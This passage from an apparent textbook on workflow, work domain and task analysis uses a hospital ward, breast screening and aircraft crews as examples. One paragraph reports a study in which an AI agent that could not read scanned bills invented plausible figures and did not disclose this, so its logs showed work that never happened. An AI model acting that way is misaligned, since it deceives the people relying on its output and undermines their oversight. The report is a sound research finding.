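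Finally, the team shows the map to the people who do the work and asks what is wrong or missing. This takes perhaps an hour and is always worth doing, yet many projects seem to skip it. *Process mapping in healthcare* (Antonacci, Lennox and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 105 studies, of which only 48% mentioned a check by stakeholders or outside experts. In more than half, researchers had drawn the map themselves, which makes a check by the workers more important. Only 42% reported acting on the results. *Process mapping in clinical healthcare settings in low-income and lower-middle-income countries* (Boegli, Gross and colleagues, 2026) found that staff had checked the map in six of 26 studies. These figures probably exaggerate the neglect, because some teams may have checked the map without reporting it.

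The form of a process map can influence which problems people notice, even when the map is accurate. In a small exploratory study, *Does the process map influence the outcome of quality improvement work?*, clinicians noticed different safety problems when using a flow diagram than when using a hierarchical task diagram with the same content. The researchers also recommended interviewing clinicians first, because some concerns do not show up well on any map.

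### Measures, and a queue of alerts

With times on the map, the team can calculate some standard measures. Cycle time is how long one item takes from start to finish, which was 14 minutes for the alert about bed 3. (Factory engineers also use the term for the interval between finished items.) Waiting is the part of that time when nobody is working on the item, here the first five minutes. An interruption makes someone break off one activity for another. Rework means repeating a step because the first result was wrong, missing or out of date, as when the nurse took the pulse again. A handover passes work or information from one party to another. This alert involved two handovers, one from the software to the nurse and one from the nurse to the doctor.

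Improving one measure can worsen another. If the nurse had left bed 7 as soon as the phone buzzed, they would have responded to the alert almost immediately, but the patient in bed 7 would have had to wait.

When alerts arrive while the nurse is busy, they form a queue. In 1961 John Little, an operations researcher, proved a relation that applies to almost any queue:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of items in the system, *λ* is the average rate at which they arrive and *W* is the average time each one spends there. Suppose that on a bad night the ward's software sends three alerts an hour and each stays open for 20 minutes, or a third of an hour. On average, 3 × 1/3 = 1 alert is open. If hourly rounds keep the nurse so busy that each alert stays open for 40 minutes, the average rises to two, even though the software still sends three alerts an hour.

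Little's law holds whatever the pattern of arrivals and whichever alert the nurse takes first, provided that alerts don't pile up indefinitely. The count and the time must cover the same part of the process. To find the number of alerts that nobody has started on, for instance, the team would use only the time before the nurse responds. The team can also use the law to calculate how long alerts stay open without timing each one. If the phone shows an average of 1.5 open alerts and three arrive each hour, an alert stays open for half an hour on average.

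The law can't be used to predict how much longer alerts will wait when the nurse gets busier. That requires a queueing model or a simulation. The average also doesn't show whether alerts arrive in bursts. The ward's software scores all eight patients on the hour, so three alerts may arrive together, followed by an hour with none.

### How activities depend on each other

Workflow analysis also shows why the parties have to coordinate. Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define coordination as managing dependencies between activities, rather than between people or departments. This suits designers because the dependencies remain when work is reassigned. For example, if a different person or a machine takes over the measurements, scoring will still depend on them.

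In *Tools for inventing organizations*, Malone, Crowston and colleagues (1999) distinguish three basic types of dependency: flow, sharing and fit. In a flow dependency, one activity produces something that another uses. The product has to be the right thing, in the right place, at the right time. On the ward, the readings for bed 3 exist by ten past midnight but are in the wrong place, on a sheet of paper. A blood pressure monitor that sent its readings straight to the record would solve this problem, but a faster monitor would not.

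Activities have a sharing dependency when they need the same resource. On the ward, measuring, answering alerts and helping patients all need the nurse. Malone and colleagues observe that flow charts usually leave sharing out, and a flow chart of the ward would have no arrow connecting bed 7 to bed 3. Lanes partly make up for this by showing everything one person has to do at a given moment.

Fit dependencies arise when several activities together produce one thing, such as when different engineers design the engine and the body of the same car. The ward has a fit dependency at the morning handover, when the day nurse needs a coherent account of each patient. If a patient has a low risk score but a doctor has ordered close observation, someone has to reconcile the two.

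Naming a dependency helps a designer find other ways of managing it. Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005), in *Coordination Theory*, illustrate this with a restaurant, which they map with one line per actor. Waiters need to know when food is ready. The kitchen can notify them by shouting, ringing a bell or paging them, or they can keep going to look. On the ward, the software can likewise send the nurse an alert, which may interrupt other work, or the nurse can check a screen from time to time and risk seeing a high score late. Crowston and colleagues accept that their theory provides concepts for describing work but no predictive laws yet, so a team still has to test which alternative works better.

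### A risk score in Swedish breast screening

Breast screening in Sweden is a large example of a machine placed at one point in an existing workflow. Normally, two radiologists read every examination. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to one in which an AI system first scored the images for risk. One radiologist then read examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The system also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

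Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly tested negative. The radiologists' reading load fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If that figure counts readings, 1,000 examinations took about 1,120 readings instead of 2,000, and about one examination in eight went to two radiologists.

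The evidence on cancers diagnosed between screenings is weaker. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76. ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore showed that the new workflow was not appreciably worse on this measure, but did not show whether it was better.

The risk score manages a sharing dependency by directing scarce second readings to the examinations most likely to need them. It also creates a new dependency. If a cancer gets a low score and the only radiologist misses it, no second radiologist will look at the images. The trial can't show how much this routing contributed to the results, because the system both chose the number of readers and helped them. Radiologists presumably found the extra cancers because of that help, or because they knew an examination was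 high-risk, since removing a reader is unlikely to reveal more cancers.

A machine at one step can also change the workload at later steps. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives figures from an interim analysis of 80,033 women, in which 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group were recalled for further tests. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The increase of two recalls per 1,000 women is small beside the 880 fewer readings, but the extra work falls on a different part of the clinic, and a measure of reading load would not include it.

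### How AI agents and people do the same tasks

The Swedish system does one narrow job, but some AI agents can carry out a whole task, and a team needs to know how they would do it. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people and agents on 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, skills they traced to 287 US occupations. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each task, and gave the same tasks to ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent.

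The researchers recorded actions such as clicks and keystrokes, along with screenshots, in effect creating an extremely detailed event log. Software split each recording where the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged related pieces into steps and labeled each step with its goal, so that people's and agents' workflows had the same form.

People and agents had 83% of their steps in common, almost always in the same order. But the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even slides and logos, while people mostly used visual tools such as PowerPoint. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. Those rates are for agents from 2025, and newer ones are much more capable.

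Some of the failures were hard to see in the workflow itself. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. Wang and colleagues found that in such cases the reconstructed steps often just repeated the user's instruction to extract the data, because agents rarely disclosed what they were doing instead. Because a log can record work that never happened, a team that studies agents has to compare it with the output.

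About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, and their workflows changed little. People who handed the whole task to AI were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. The 17.7% figure is uncertain because it seems to rest on about three of the 48 recordings, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the people who handed over the whole task were less skilled to begin with.

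They also tried dividing a task between a person and an agent. Manus had failed at a data analysis because it got stuck finding the files. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The obstacle was a flow dependency like the one on the ward, where the readings exist but the software cannot reach them.

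## Work domain analysis: mapping purposes, constraints and resources

A workflow map covers only sequences of events that someone has observed, recorded or planned. The map of the example ward at midnight does not help when the risk software stops at two in the morning, unless an analyst has observed such a failure. Work domain analysis addresses this problem by leaving out sequence and mapping the purposes, constraints and resources of the work, which stay much the same whatever happens during the shift.

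### Constraints and procedures

Naikar (2011), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, defines a constraint as a limit on behaviour that people must respect if the system is to perform effectively. On the ward, the nurse can be at only one bed at a time, and a score can't be more recent than the readings it is based on. A procedure gives the steps for an event that its writers foresaw, but these limits also hold on nights that no procedure covers. They still leave many possible ways of working.

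The difference matters when a rule does not fit the situation. Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, cite a field study of a large US fire department. Its procedures forbid crews to attack a fire from opposite sides, because one crew can push the fire into the other, but a firefighter described a fire where this was the main tactic. The danger existed at that fire too, but a crew that understands the danger can judge when breaking the rule is worth the risk.

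Naikar and Elix sort methods of analysis into three types. Normative methods specify how people should do the work, and descriptive methods record how they do it now. These two types roughly match the distinction between work as imagined and work as done. Formative methods set out how people could do the work effectively, including in ways nobody has tried yet.

Work domain analysis is the first of five stages in a formative framework called cognitive work analysis. The later stages cover the activities the work requires, the strategies for carrying them out, the organisation of the work and the abilities people need. Jens Rasmussen and colleagues developed the framework at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory in the 1960s and 1970s, and Kim Vicente published an influential account of it in 1999.

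Rasmussen's group began by studying the reliability of nuclear reactor equipment, but found that accidents still happened when the hardware was extremely reliable. They therefore examined 29 cases from the nuclear industry and 100 from air transport. According to Naikar, human error accounted for about three quarters of the accidents, and the errors arose when workers met unfamiliar situations that designers could not have anticipated. In nearly all cases, the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system. "Nearly all" may be an overestimate, because missing information is easier to identify after an accident than before one. Because of this finding, the group aimed to describe systems in a way that helps people reason about any event.

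### Building the hierarchy

To learn how people reason about equipment, Rasmussen and Jensen asked six professional technicians to think aloud while they looked for faults in eight types of electronic instrument. The researchers recorded 45 cases and analysed 30 in detail. The technicians kept switching between thinking about what the equipment was for and thinking about what its physical parts were doing. The same pattern appeared in a study of a power plant. Rasmussen developed it into the abstraction hierarchy, a map of the work domain that usually has five levels.

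In *The Future Flight Deck*, Stanton, Harris and Starr (2015) built a hierarchy for an airliner while investigating whether a single pilot could fly it. The table shows part of their hierarchy beside an invented one for the ward.

| Level | What belongs there | Airliner | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | The reasons the system exists | Transport people and cargo safely and efficiently; increase the shareholders' dividend | Keep patients safe overnight and help them recover |
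| Values and priorities | Criteria for judging progress towards the purposes | Passenger comfort, low risk, full use of the aircraft, low operating costs | Early detection of deterioration, undisturbed sleep |
| General functions | What has to happen, whatever the equipment | Fly, navigate, communicate, manage systems, warn | Watch for deterioration, respond to it, keep patients comfortable |
| Physical processes | What the objects can do | Show airspeed, produce thrust, prevent icing | Measure vital signs, store readings, calculate scores, send alerts, summon help |
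| Objects | The physical resources, including software | Flight displays, throttle, landing gear, anti-ice system | Blood pressure monitor, thermometer, record, risk software, phone, printed scoring chart, call bells |

Stanton and colleagues named the purposes first, then listed the objects and what each could do, and finally linked the objects to the purposes through the functions in between. On the ward, an analyst could ask managers and nurses what the night shift is for, walk round listing the equipment, and then ask which functions each item supports.

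Links join entries on neighbouring levels. Following a link upwards answers "why?", and following it downwards answers "how?". For example, the ward measures vital signs to watch for deterioration (why) and uses the blood pressure monitor and the thermometer to do so (how). The analyst reads each link in both directions and removes or rewords any that makes sense in only one. An entry can link to several others above or below it. The record, for instance, supports both the calculation of scores and the doctor's choice of treatment.

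The upper levels also show conflicts that a workflow map would leave out. Hourly measurements would help the ward detect deterioration earlier, but they would wake patients. The lanes of a workflow map contain steps in the work, so neither early detection nor patients' sleep would appear in them as a goal.

A second axis runs from the whole system to its parts, for example from the ward to one bed, the thermometer at that bed and the thermometer's battery. Adding this axis turns the hierarchy into a grid called the abstraction-decomposition space. Rasmussen's technicians mostly moved along the grid's diagonal, thinking about the purposes of the whole system and the physical details of small components. Similarly, a nurse thinks about the safety of all eight patients and the flat battery in one thermometer. For a ward with simple equipment, the first axis is probably enough.

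The hierarchy does not assign work to anyone. Naikar points to a model of patient treatment in which Rasmussen and colleagues divided the hospital's side into cure, care and administration before marking which staff dealt with each. Nurses dealt with all three. Most other analysts had drawn a separate model for each group of people. Naikar prefers the hospital version because roles shift with circumstances while the domains stay fairly constant. A model based on the nurse's present job would likewise be out of date as soon as a machine took over part of that job.

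### Following a failure through the map

Suppose the ward's risk software stops at two in the morning. On the map, links lead up from the software to calculating scores and sending alerts, then to watching for deterioration, then to early detection, and then to keeping patients safe. The analyst follows every other link down from "watch for deterioration" to find what else could serve that function. The nurse can add up scores on the printed chart after the four o'clock round. Adding them up takes one minute for each of the eight patients. Patients can ring their call bells, although a patient who is losing consciousness may not. The nurse can also look in on each bed, but can't see a slow fall in blood pressure.

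These alternatives help only if the nurse knows that the software has stopped. A silent phone can mean either that all eight patients are stable or that the software is no longer calculating their scores. Displaying the time of the last score would let the nurse tell the difference, so this display is an observability requirement for the software.

The map also shows which backups depend on the same resource. If a network failure stops the software and blocks access to the record, the nurse still has the printed chart but can't look up earlier readings to compare with the new ones. The sheet of paper in the nurse's pocket, which made the midnight scores late, may hold the only earlier readings within reach. A hospital that banned the sheet to get fresher data would unknowingly remove a backup.

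In *Pathways to Failure?*, Salmon, Lenne and colleagues used the hierarchy in a similar way to predict accidents at railway level crossings. They describe the study as exploratory. The hierarchy contains no probabilities, so a team that uses it to trace failures also needs incident records or expert judgement to decide which ones to address.

### Who could do what, and when

The next stage of cognitive work analysis adds situations. Its contextual activity template, which Naikar, Moylan and Pearce (2006), in *Analysing activity in complex systems with cognitive work analysis*, introduced, is a grid with functions down the side and situations across the top. An empty cell means that nobody can perform the function in that situation. A dashed box means that someone can, and a circle with a bar through it means that someone typically does. (A companion tool, the decision ladder, breaks down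 the decisions inside a function.)

The grid becomes more useful for designing teams when analysts also mark who could fill each cell. In this invented version for the ward, brackets show who could take over a function that someone else normally performs:

| Function | Normal night | Software stopped | Nurse tied up at bed 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure patients | Nurse | Nurse | Nobody |
| Calculate scores | Software (nurse) | Nurse | Software, from old readings |
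| Notice deterioration | Nurse and software | Nurse | Software, from old readings |
| Respond at the bedside | Nurse (doctor) | Nurse (doctor) | Doctor, if someone calls |
| Prescribe treatment | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

The nurse is a backup for calculating scores. On a normal night, both the nurse and the software can notice deterioration, which is an advantage unless the nurse starts to leave it to the software. The last column shows a gap during an emergency, when nobody can measure the other seven patients. The software seems to cover for the nurse in that column, but its scores become more out of date the longer the emergency lasts. The doctor can respond only if somebody calls, and the nurse who would normally call is busy. The hospital could let the software alert the doctor directly when the nurse doesn't acknowledge an alert, an option that a design team would have little reason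 to consider if it looked only at normal nights.

Stanton and colleagues filled in such a grid for an airliner with two pilots. The grid had 25 functions and 400 cells, 240 of which they assigned to people or to the aircraft's automation. A single party typically handled ten of the functions, and two or more shared the other 15. The researchers then counted the functional demands on each party. The count was 90 for the pilot flying the aircraft and 160 for the second pilot, who monitors. Without the second pilot, the remaining pilot's count rose to 217. If a pilot on the ground took over the monitoring, it returned to 90.

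The return to 90 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Stanton and colleagues gave the ground pilot the same functions as the second pilot, which made that figure almost inevitable. They also intended the ground pilot to support several aircraft at once, but the 160 covers only one. A count of functions also doesn't measure cognitive workload, since one function may take a glance and another ten minutes of hard thought. To test what the grid can't, they proposed flight simulator trials as the next step.

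Naikar and Elix think earlier versions of the framework paid too much attention to familiar situations. Analysts described who did what before or during surgery, but not who could do it in an unforeseen emergency. Naikar and Elix suggest looking for limits that hold in every situation, which can come from six criteria: regulations, safety, access to information and controls, competence, coordination and workload.

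The analysts applied the criteria to a planned maritime surveillance aircraft. Regulations required the captain to be one of the flying crew, so only the flying crew could take on work that needed the captain's authority, such as arming weapons. Looking for targets by eye required a window, which only four stations had. Each of these stations had one person, and any one or more of the four could do the looking, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations. The analysts left the choice to the crew, who would know the circumstances.

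Workload and coordination rarely set firm limits, because a crew may accept a heavy load for an hour if the alternative is worse. The approach is therefore more useful for ruling out unworkable teams than for identifying the best one.

### A crew for an aircraft nobody had built

The best-known use of the method for team design began when Australia planned to buy an airborne early warning and control aircraft, which carries radar and a crew who watch the airspace and direct fighters. Nobody had built the aircraft yet, and it was too advanced for existing aircraft to serve as a guide. Some standard techniques for designing teams start from observation of current work and others from a full list of task sequences, but neither was available. Naikar and three colleagues instead used the first stages of cognitive work analysis, as they reported in *Designing Teams for First-of-a-Kind, Complex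 Systems* (2003).

Their design allowed the crew's size, levels of command and members' roles to vary. In one seven-person version, most members had a main role and could also do general surveillance. A deputy could take over administrative duties when the mission commander was too busy. In quieter periods, the deputy could do other work or relieve colleagues so that everyone got more rest.

Subject-matter experts judged the team design suitable and better than the others they had considered, and the Royal Australian Air Force adopted it. The analysis also led the defence department to change the aircraft's technical specifications to suit the crew. The changes cost nothing because the department had not yet signed a contract with the manufacturer.

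Naikar judges the project by whether the analysis influenced practice and whether it contributed something that standard techniques could not. The project met both criteria, but neither shows that the crew would perform well. Naikar writes that there is no empirical evidence that the method produced an effective team, or a better one than other techniques would have. The department took precautions in case the design proved unsuitable. Even results from the finished aircraft would be hard to interpret, because a good set of displays could make almost any crew structure work. The change to the specifications is the more persuasive result, since it shows that the analysis found mismatches between crew and aircraft while they could still be corrected at no cost.

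Experiments on displays provide stronger evidence. Ecological interface design builds displays from the abstraction hierarchy, so that operators can see purposes and functions as well as the state of the equipment. Naikar found in a review that people generally performed better with these displays than with existing ones on unusual or complex tasks, and no worse on routine tasks. The advantage remained when both displays used only letters and numbers, which suggests that it came from the information rather than better graphics. Performance also improved as researchers added information from higher levels of the hierarchy.

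Most of these experiments simulated industrial processes, and other fields had only one or two each. They support the idea that people handle unfamiliar problems better when they can see how equipment relates to its purpose, but they provide little evidence on whether the same map leads to a better division of work between people and machines.

### Whether different analysts draw the same map

If two competent analysts produced quite different hierarchies for the same ward, a designer could not tell which features came from the work and which from the analyst. *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering* examines this problem by comparing models its authors had made at about the same time for two similar naval combat vessels. The models were similar in scope and content.

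In 2004, the same researchers published a fuller comparison of independently developed models of command and control, and these also agreed on fundamental purposes and constraints. Some of the differences came from the models' scope and level of detail, which a team can settle before it starts modelling. Others came from choices with no single right answer, such as how to represent sensors, how to express certain abstract constraints and how much to combine in one model.

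On the ward, an analyst who treats the blood pressure monitor only as a source of information about the patient would never ask what happens when this sensor gives false readings. Including the monitor as an object in the analysis would let the team trace the effects.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers compared their own work, and because the ships were similar rather than identical, some differences may reflect the ships. Specialists who learned the same method may also agree more than a hospital team using it for the first time. Even published models contain debatable links. Stanton and colleagues link the need to keep the aircraft flying to passenger comfort and full use of the aircraft, but not to low risk, which many analysts would have put first. A team can reduce the problem by having two people draw the map separately, then asking the staff to settle the differences.

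### Effort, and the distance to a specification

Work domain analysis takes a lot of time. In *One Work Analysis, Two Domains*, Cummings, Tappan and Mikkelsen (2013) note that it can require extensive interviews, document reviews and observation. They looked for a way to spread this effort by applying one analysis to two fields. Naikar adds that the whole framework is hard to learn and do well.

In 2005 Naikar and two colleagues published explicit guidelines for work domain analysis, partly to reduce experts' effort and partly so that others could test the method. They presented the guidelines as a series of steps, but in practice analysts move back and forth between steps, so Naikar later rewrote them as questions to consider in any order. In *Cognitive Work Analysis*, a doctoral thesis on military command, Jenkins (2008) developed software for producing the models.

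Narrowing the subject saves more effort. Stanton and colleagues kept their airliner model manageable by leaving out the components of each system, which was reasonable because they were studying how many pilots to carry. A hospital that only wants to know what happens when the risk software fails could map the functions connected to the software and leave out others, such as catering.

Another criticism is that a hierarchy needs much more work before programmers can use it as a specification. For example, "Watch for deterioration" doesn't tell them what to put on the screen. *Extracting Design Information from the Outputs of Systems Analysis*, by Read, Salmon and colleagues, addresses this problem through a case study of public transport ticketing. Their group has developed tools for turning the analysis into a design, including a template in which designers record the features of every part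 of a proposed system. Naikar and Elix doubt that the template guarantees a coordinated design, based on four participants' ratings in one case study.

*Integrating cognitive analyses in a large scale system design* (2003) describes how engineers on a naval project built matrices linking the hierarchy to the concepts that systems engineers use. By cross-referencing the matrices, they could trace design decisions back to the analysis and connect their work with that of other design teams. The results informed recommendations on levels of automation, human roles and early displays for a ship's combat command centre. On the ward, a row in such a matrix might link "watch for deterioration" to the requirement that the phone display the time of the last score, so that anyone who later wanted to remove that display could see what it was for.

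### Maps of systems that contain AI

Analysts have disagreed about whether a machine belongs on the map. Vicente defined the work domain as the system that people and automation control, independent of any particular worker or machine. Some readers concluded that the map must leave automation out. Naikar thinks the map can include a machine's relatively permanent properties, but not its behaviour. On this view, the ward's map should show that the software calculates scores from readings in the record, but not the alerts it sends on a particular night.

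The distinction is harder to apply to AI agents, whose abilities may change with the next update. A cautious analyst would map only the limits that the organisation controls, such as which records an agent can read and which orders it has no authority to give.

In *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids*, Figueiredo (2025) applied cognitive work analysis to assistants such as Siri and Google Assistant. Over seven weeks, 23 Brazilian children aged nine to eleven, parents and teachers took part in interviews and observations. The children used the assistants for schoolwork, discovery and entertainment, and moved easily between the three. The analysis also covered the adults who helped them. Commercial assistants often supply a ready-made answer, so Figueiredo wrote conversation "recipes" that copied the way parents support a child through homework.

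Figueiredo then tested the recipes on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in 1,200 simulated exchanges. With a recipe, the model produced more guiding questions than with an unstructured prompt, and the questions were deeper and more varied. No children took part, so the test can't show whether they would learn more. It also can't show what the seven weeks of analysis added, because an experienced teacher might have written equally good recipes without it. Measuring the analysis's contribution would require a comparison with such a teacher's recipes.

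## Task analysis: breaking down goals and uncovering decisions

The domain map of the example ward includes responding to deterioration as one function. Task analysis adds what the nurse has to do when the phone buzzes about bed 3 at one in the morning, in what order, and how the nurse can tell whether the patient is really getting worse. Most teams need both hierarchical and cognitive task analysis, because a hierarchy can easily reduce the hardest part of a job to a box labelled "assess patient".

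### Goals, operations and plans

The psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan published hierarchical task analysis in 1967. They had been working on training for operators in steel and petrochemical plants. These operators spent more time monitoring and deciding than moving, so time-and-motion study captured little of their job. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett (2003) explains that the method starts from goals because people doing complex work reach the same goal by different routes. A list of actions without their purposes can therefore mislead.

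The basic unit is an operation, which consists of a goal, an input that makes the goal active, an action, and feedback that shows whether the person has reached the goal. When someone drives a nail into a plank, the input is a nail that sticks out, the action is a blow of the hammer, and the feedback is a nail flush with the wood. Analysts often forget the feedback, according to Annett, perhaps because they write "do this" when they should write "achieve this state".

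A plan gives the rule for when to carry out each operation. It can be a fixed sequence, a choice that depends on circumstances, or an instruction to do several things at the same time. All three occur in this invented breakdown of "respond to an alert", which has three levels:

| Goal | Sub-goals | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Respond to an alert | 1. Read the alert<br>2. Establish whether the patient is deteriorating<br>3. Settle the treatment with the doctor<br>4. Acknowledge the alert on the phone | Do 1, then 2. If the patient is deteriorating, do 3. Then do 4. |
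| 2. Establish whether the patient is deteriorating | 2.1 Check how old the readings are<br>2.2 Take fresh readings<br>2.3 Compare the patient with their usual state | Do 2.1. If the readings are more than 30 minutes old, do 2.2. Then do 2.3. |
| 3. Settle the treatment with the doctor | 3.1 Reach the doctor<br>3.2 Give the doctor the facts<br>3.3 Agree on a treatment<br>3.4 Keep watching the patient | Do 3.1 to 3.3 in order, and 3.4 throughout. |

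Before drawing anything like this, the analyst decides what the analysis is for and gets the people involved to agree on the goals. Annett suggests asking what evidence would show that someone had reached a goal, and what would happen if they failed. On the ward, a manager might consider an alert dealt with when the phone shows it as acknowledged, while the nurse might consider it dealt with when somebody has seen the patient. Under the manager's definition, the nurse could meet the goal by tapping the screen, even if nobody had seen the patient.

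The analyst then collects information from several sources, drafts the hierarchy and shows it to the people who provided information, who often remember exceptions once they see the task on paper. Finally, the analyst identifies the operations most likely to cause trouble, proposes remedies and, if possible, tests them.

### When to stop

An analyst could go on dividing operations for ever. Taking a pulse involves finding the wrist, and finding the wrist involves moving the blanket. Annett and Duncan's rule is to stop when the probability of failure, *p*, multiplied by the cost of failure, *c*, is acceptably low. Suppose the ward measures cost as minutes of delay and accepts an expected loss of one minute per alert. With invented figures, the rule gives different answers for two branches:

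| Operation | *p* | *c* | *p* × *c* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Acknowledge the alert | 1 in 20 | 2 minutes, to deal with a repeat alert | 0.1 minutes | Stop |
| 3.2 Give the doctor the facts | 1 in 10 | 60 minutes, because treatment starts late | 6 minutes | Break down further |

The analyst does not break operation 4 down further, but splits operation 3.2 into three smaller operations: saying which readings have changed, how old they are, and what is normal for this patient. Both probabilities are guesses, as they usually are in practice, but a fivefold error in either would not change the decision. The expected loss would still be only half a minute if forgetting to acknowledge an alert were five times as likely, and would still be 1.2 minutes if a poor phone call were five times less likely.

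The rule works less well for rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 1,000 alerts and delays treatment by 500 minutes has an expected delay of half a minute per alert, so the analyst would stop breaking the task down, even though a patient could die. A team can guard against this by setting a separate limit on severity and continuing to break down any task whose failure could exceed it, however unlikely that failure is.

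Annett traces the reasoning behind the search for large errors to Alphonse Chapanis, who wrote about systems analysis in 1951. If the sources of error are independent, their variances add up:

σ²(total) = σ₁² + σ₂² + …

Suppose the time the nurse takes to reach the patient has a standard deviation of eight minutes, and the time taken to reach the doctor has a standard deviation of two minutes. If the two times are independent, the total variance is 64 + 4 = 68. Halving the larger standard deviation reduces the total variance to 20, while halving the smaller one reduces it only to 65. Independence is a strong assumption on a ward, since a nurse who is busy with another patient will probably be late for both.

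How far to break down a task also depends on the purpose of the analysis. A training course for novices needs far more detail than a new screen for experienced staff. In a 1982 study of air traffic control, the analyst stopped at tasks that controllers could recognise and rate as especially demanding or satisfying. The designers could then use the ratings to decide what to consider automating. Such ratings are useful for function allocation because a designer who looked only at errors might automate the part of the job that people most enjoy.

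### What experts leave out

An experienced nurse may complete operation 2.3, comparing the patient with their usual state, in a few seconds and may be unable to explain it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this difficulty in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". In a review of the field, *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* describes cognitive task analysis as aimed at decisions like the nurse's, which an observer cannot see.

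Annett describes skilled industrial operators who were not sure which cues they used for an important decision. Experimenters blocked their sources of information and found that the operators were listening to the machinery without realising it, though they might have been expected to look at the product. An engineer who moved them to a quiet control room based on an interview would have removed a cue that nobody had mentioned.

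Such omissions are easier to demonstrate than to count, because a count requires a complete account of the work, and often the expert is the only source for one. Records of what experts do can partly fill the gap. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used a collection of online maths lessons in which expert tutors had written replies to pupils' mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps, with encouraging the pupil listed as one of ten possible strategies. When the 2024 model GPT-4o inferred the experts' steps from 320 of the conversations, acknowledging the pupil's effort was a separate step near the beginning.

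This suggests that the tutors understated something they did routinely. But GPT-4o also listed steps about confidence and tone when given no conversations, so some of the emphasis came from the model's general knowledge rather than the tutors' behaviour.

### The critical decision method, pass by pass

Gary Klein and colleagues published the critical decision method in 1989. *BC Protocol* (2026), a paper on recording experts' reasoning to train language models, places it among the techniques that engineers once used to fill expert systems with if-then rules. The interviewer asks about one real incident and goes over it several times, usually four. Suppose a nurse on the example ward once phoned the doctor about a patient in bed 6 who had a low risk score, and the nurse was right to worry.

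On the first pass, the nurse chooses the incident and tells the story without interruption. The story takes two minutes and explains very little. The patient "didn't look right", so the nurse phoned.

The interviewer then draws a timeline, checks it with the nurse and marks the points where the nurse could have done something else. The nurse now remembers walking past the bed, carrying on, and coming back 20 minutes later.

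The third pass takes longest. At each marked point, the interviewer asks what the nurse saw and heard, what they expected to happen next, what they were trying to achieve and which other options they considered. The interviewer learns that the patient had talked all evening and then gone quiet.

On the last pass, the interviewer changes the facts, asking whether a nurse in their first month on the job would have come back, and what would have happened if the patient had arrived an hour earlier. The nurse answers that the silence would have meant nothing without the evening's conversation.

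The software reads only the four vital signs, so it cannot detect the cue. A remote nurse watching several wards would also miss it, as would the ward's own nurse if the patient had been admitted at two in the morning. A plan to replace the nurse's rounds with sensors would have to make up for the loss of this cue.

The method depends on what people remember and how they explain themselves. Wingren, Andersson and colleagues (2025) note in *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction* that people may construct some of these explanations after the event. The nurse in the story about bed 6 knows how it ended, and may now remember the silence as more striking than it was. Collecting several incidents from several nurses gives some protection, because a cue that keeps coming up is less likely to be invented.

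### From an interview answer to a requirement

Going through one incident in detail can take an hour. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) wrote the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* for developers with less time. The guide, published by MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, shortens the critical decision method to a quick request for examples. Most of the interview goes to a knowledge audit, whose questions each probe one aspect of expertise, such as noticing, improvising or spotting anomalies.

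McDermott and colleagues adapted the audit by linking these aspects to ten themes in the research on human-machine teams, including observability, predictability and directability. To learn about observability, the interviewer asks what the person wants the automation to report while it works, and about a time when a system's behavior confused them. Questions about improvising address directability, because a person whose plan has failed may need to redirect the machine. An interview lasts about 90 minutes, including 60 for the audit, and the guide recommends at least three to five experts in each role. For the ward's nurses and doctors, that means 9 to 15 hours of interviews.

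The analysts then label each useful answer with one or more themes and turn groups of similar answers into requirements. In one of the guide's examples, an interviewee discussing a planning tool for Army battalions said that users should be able to see the assumptions and inputs behind an automated result. The analysts labeled this answer "calibrated trust", which means knowing when to rely on the system and when not to. They then wrote a "user story", a short statement of who wants what, in which a user asks for access to the assumptions and inputs behind the tool's analyses and recommendations.

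A nurse on the ward might say, "I'd want to know if it's using my midnight numbers." The analyst files the answer under observability and drafts a requirement: the software shall display, beside each score, the age of the oldest reading used to calculate it. A tester could check whether the finished software does this.

The requirement has a flaw that is visible only when it is compared with the workflow analysis. The record stores the time when the nurse typed in a reading, so the phone would show bed 3's readings as half their real age. The ward also needs a place to enter the time of measurement, which the nurse would have to fill in eight times a round.

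The guide's advice that interviewers reassure experts the machine will not replace them is doubtful. An analyst whose findings will influence which functions are automated can't honestly promise that, and an expert who later learned the promise was false would have little reason to help again.

### Where a machine's advice enters a decision

Interviews produce cues and judgements in no particular order. Rasmussen, who developed the abstraction hierarchy, also created the decision ladder, a template for arranging them. One side of the ladder goes up from noticing that something needs attention, to observing, to identifying the situation. At the top, the person weighs what the situation means for their goals. The other side goes down from choosing a task, to planning the steps, to carrying them out.

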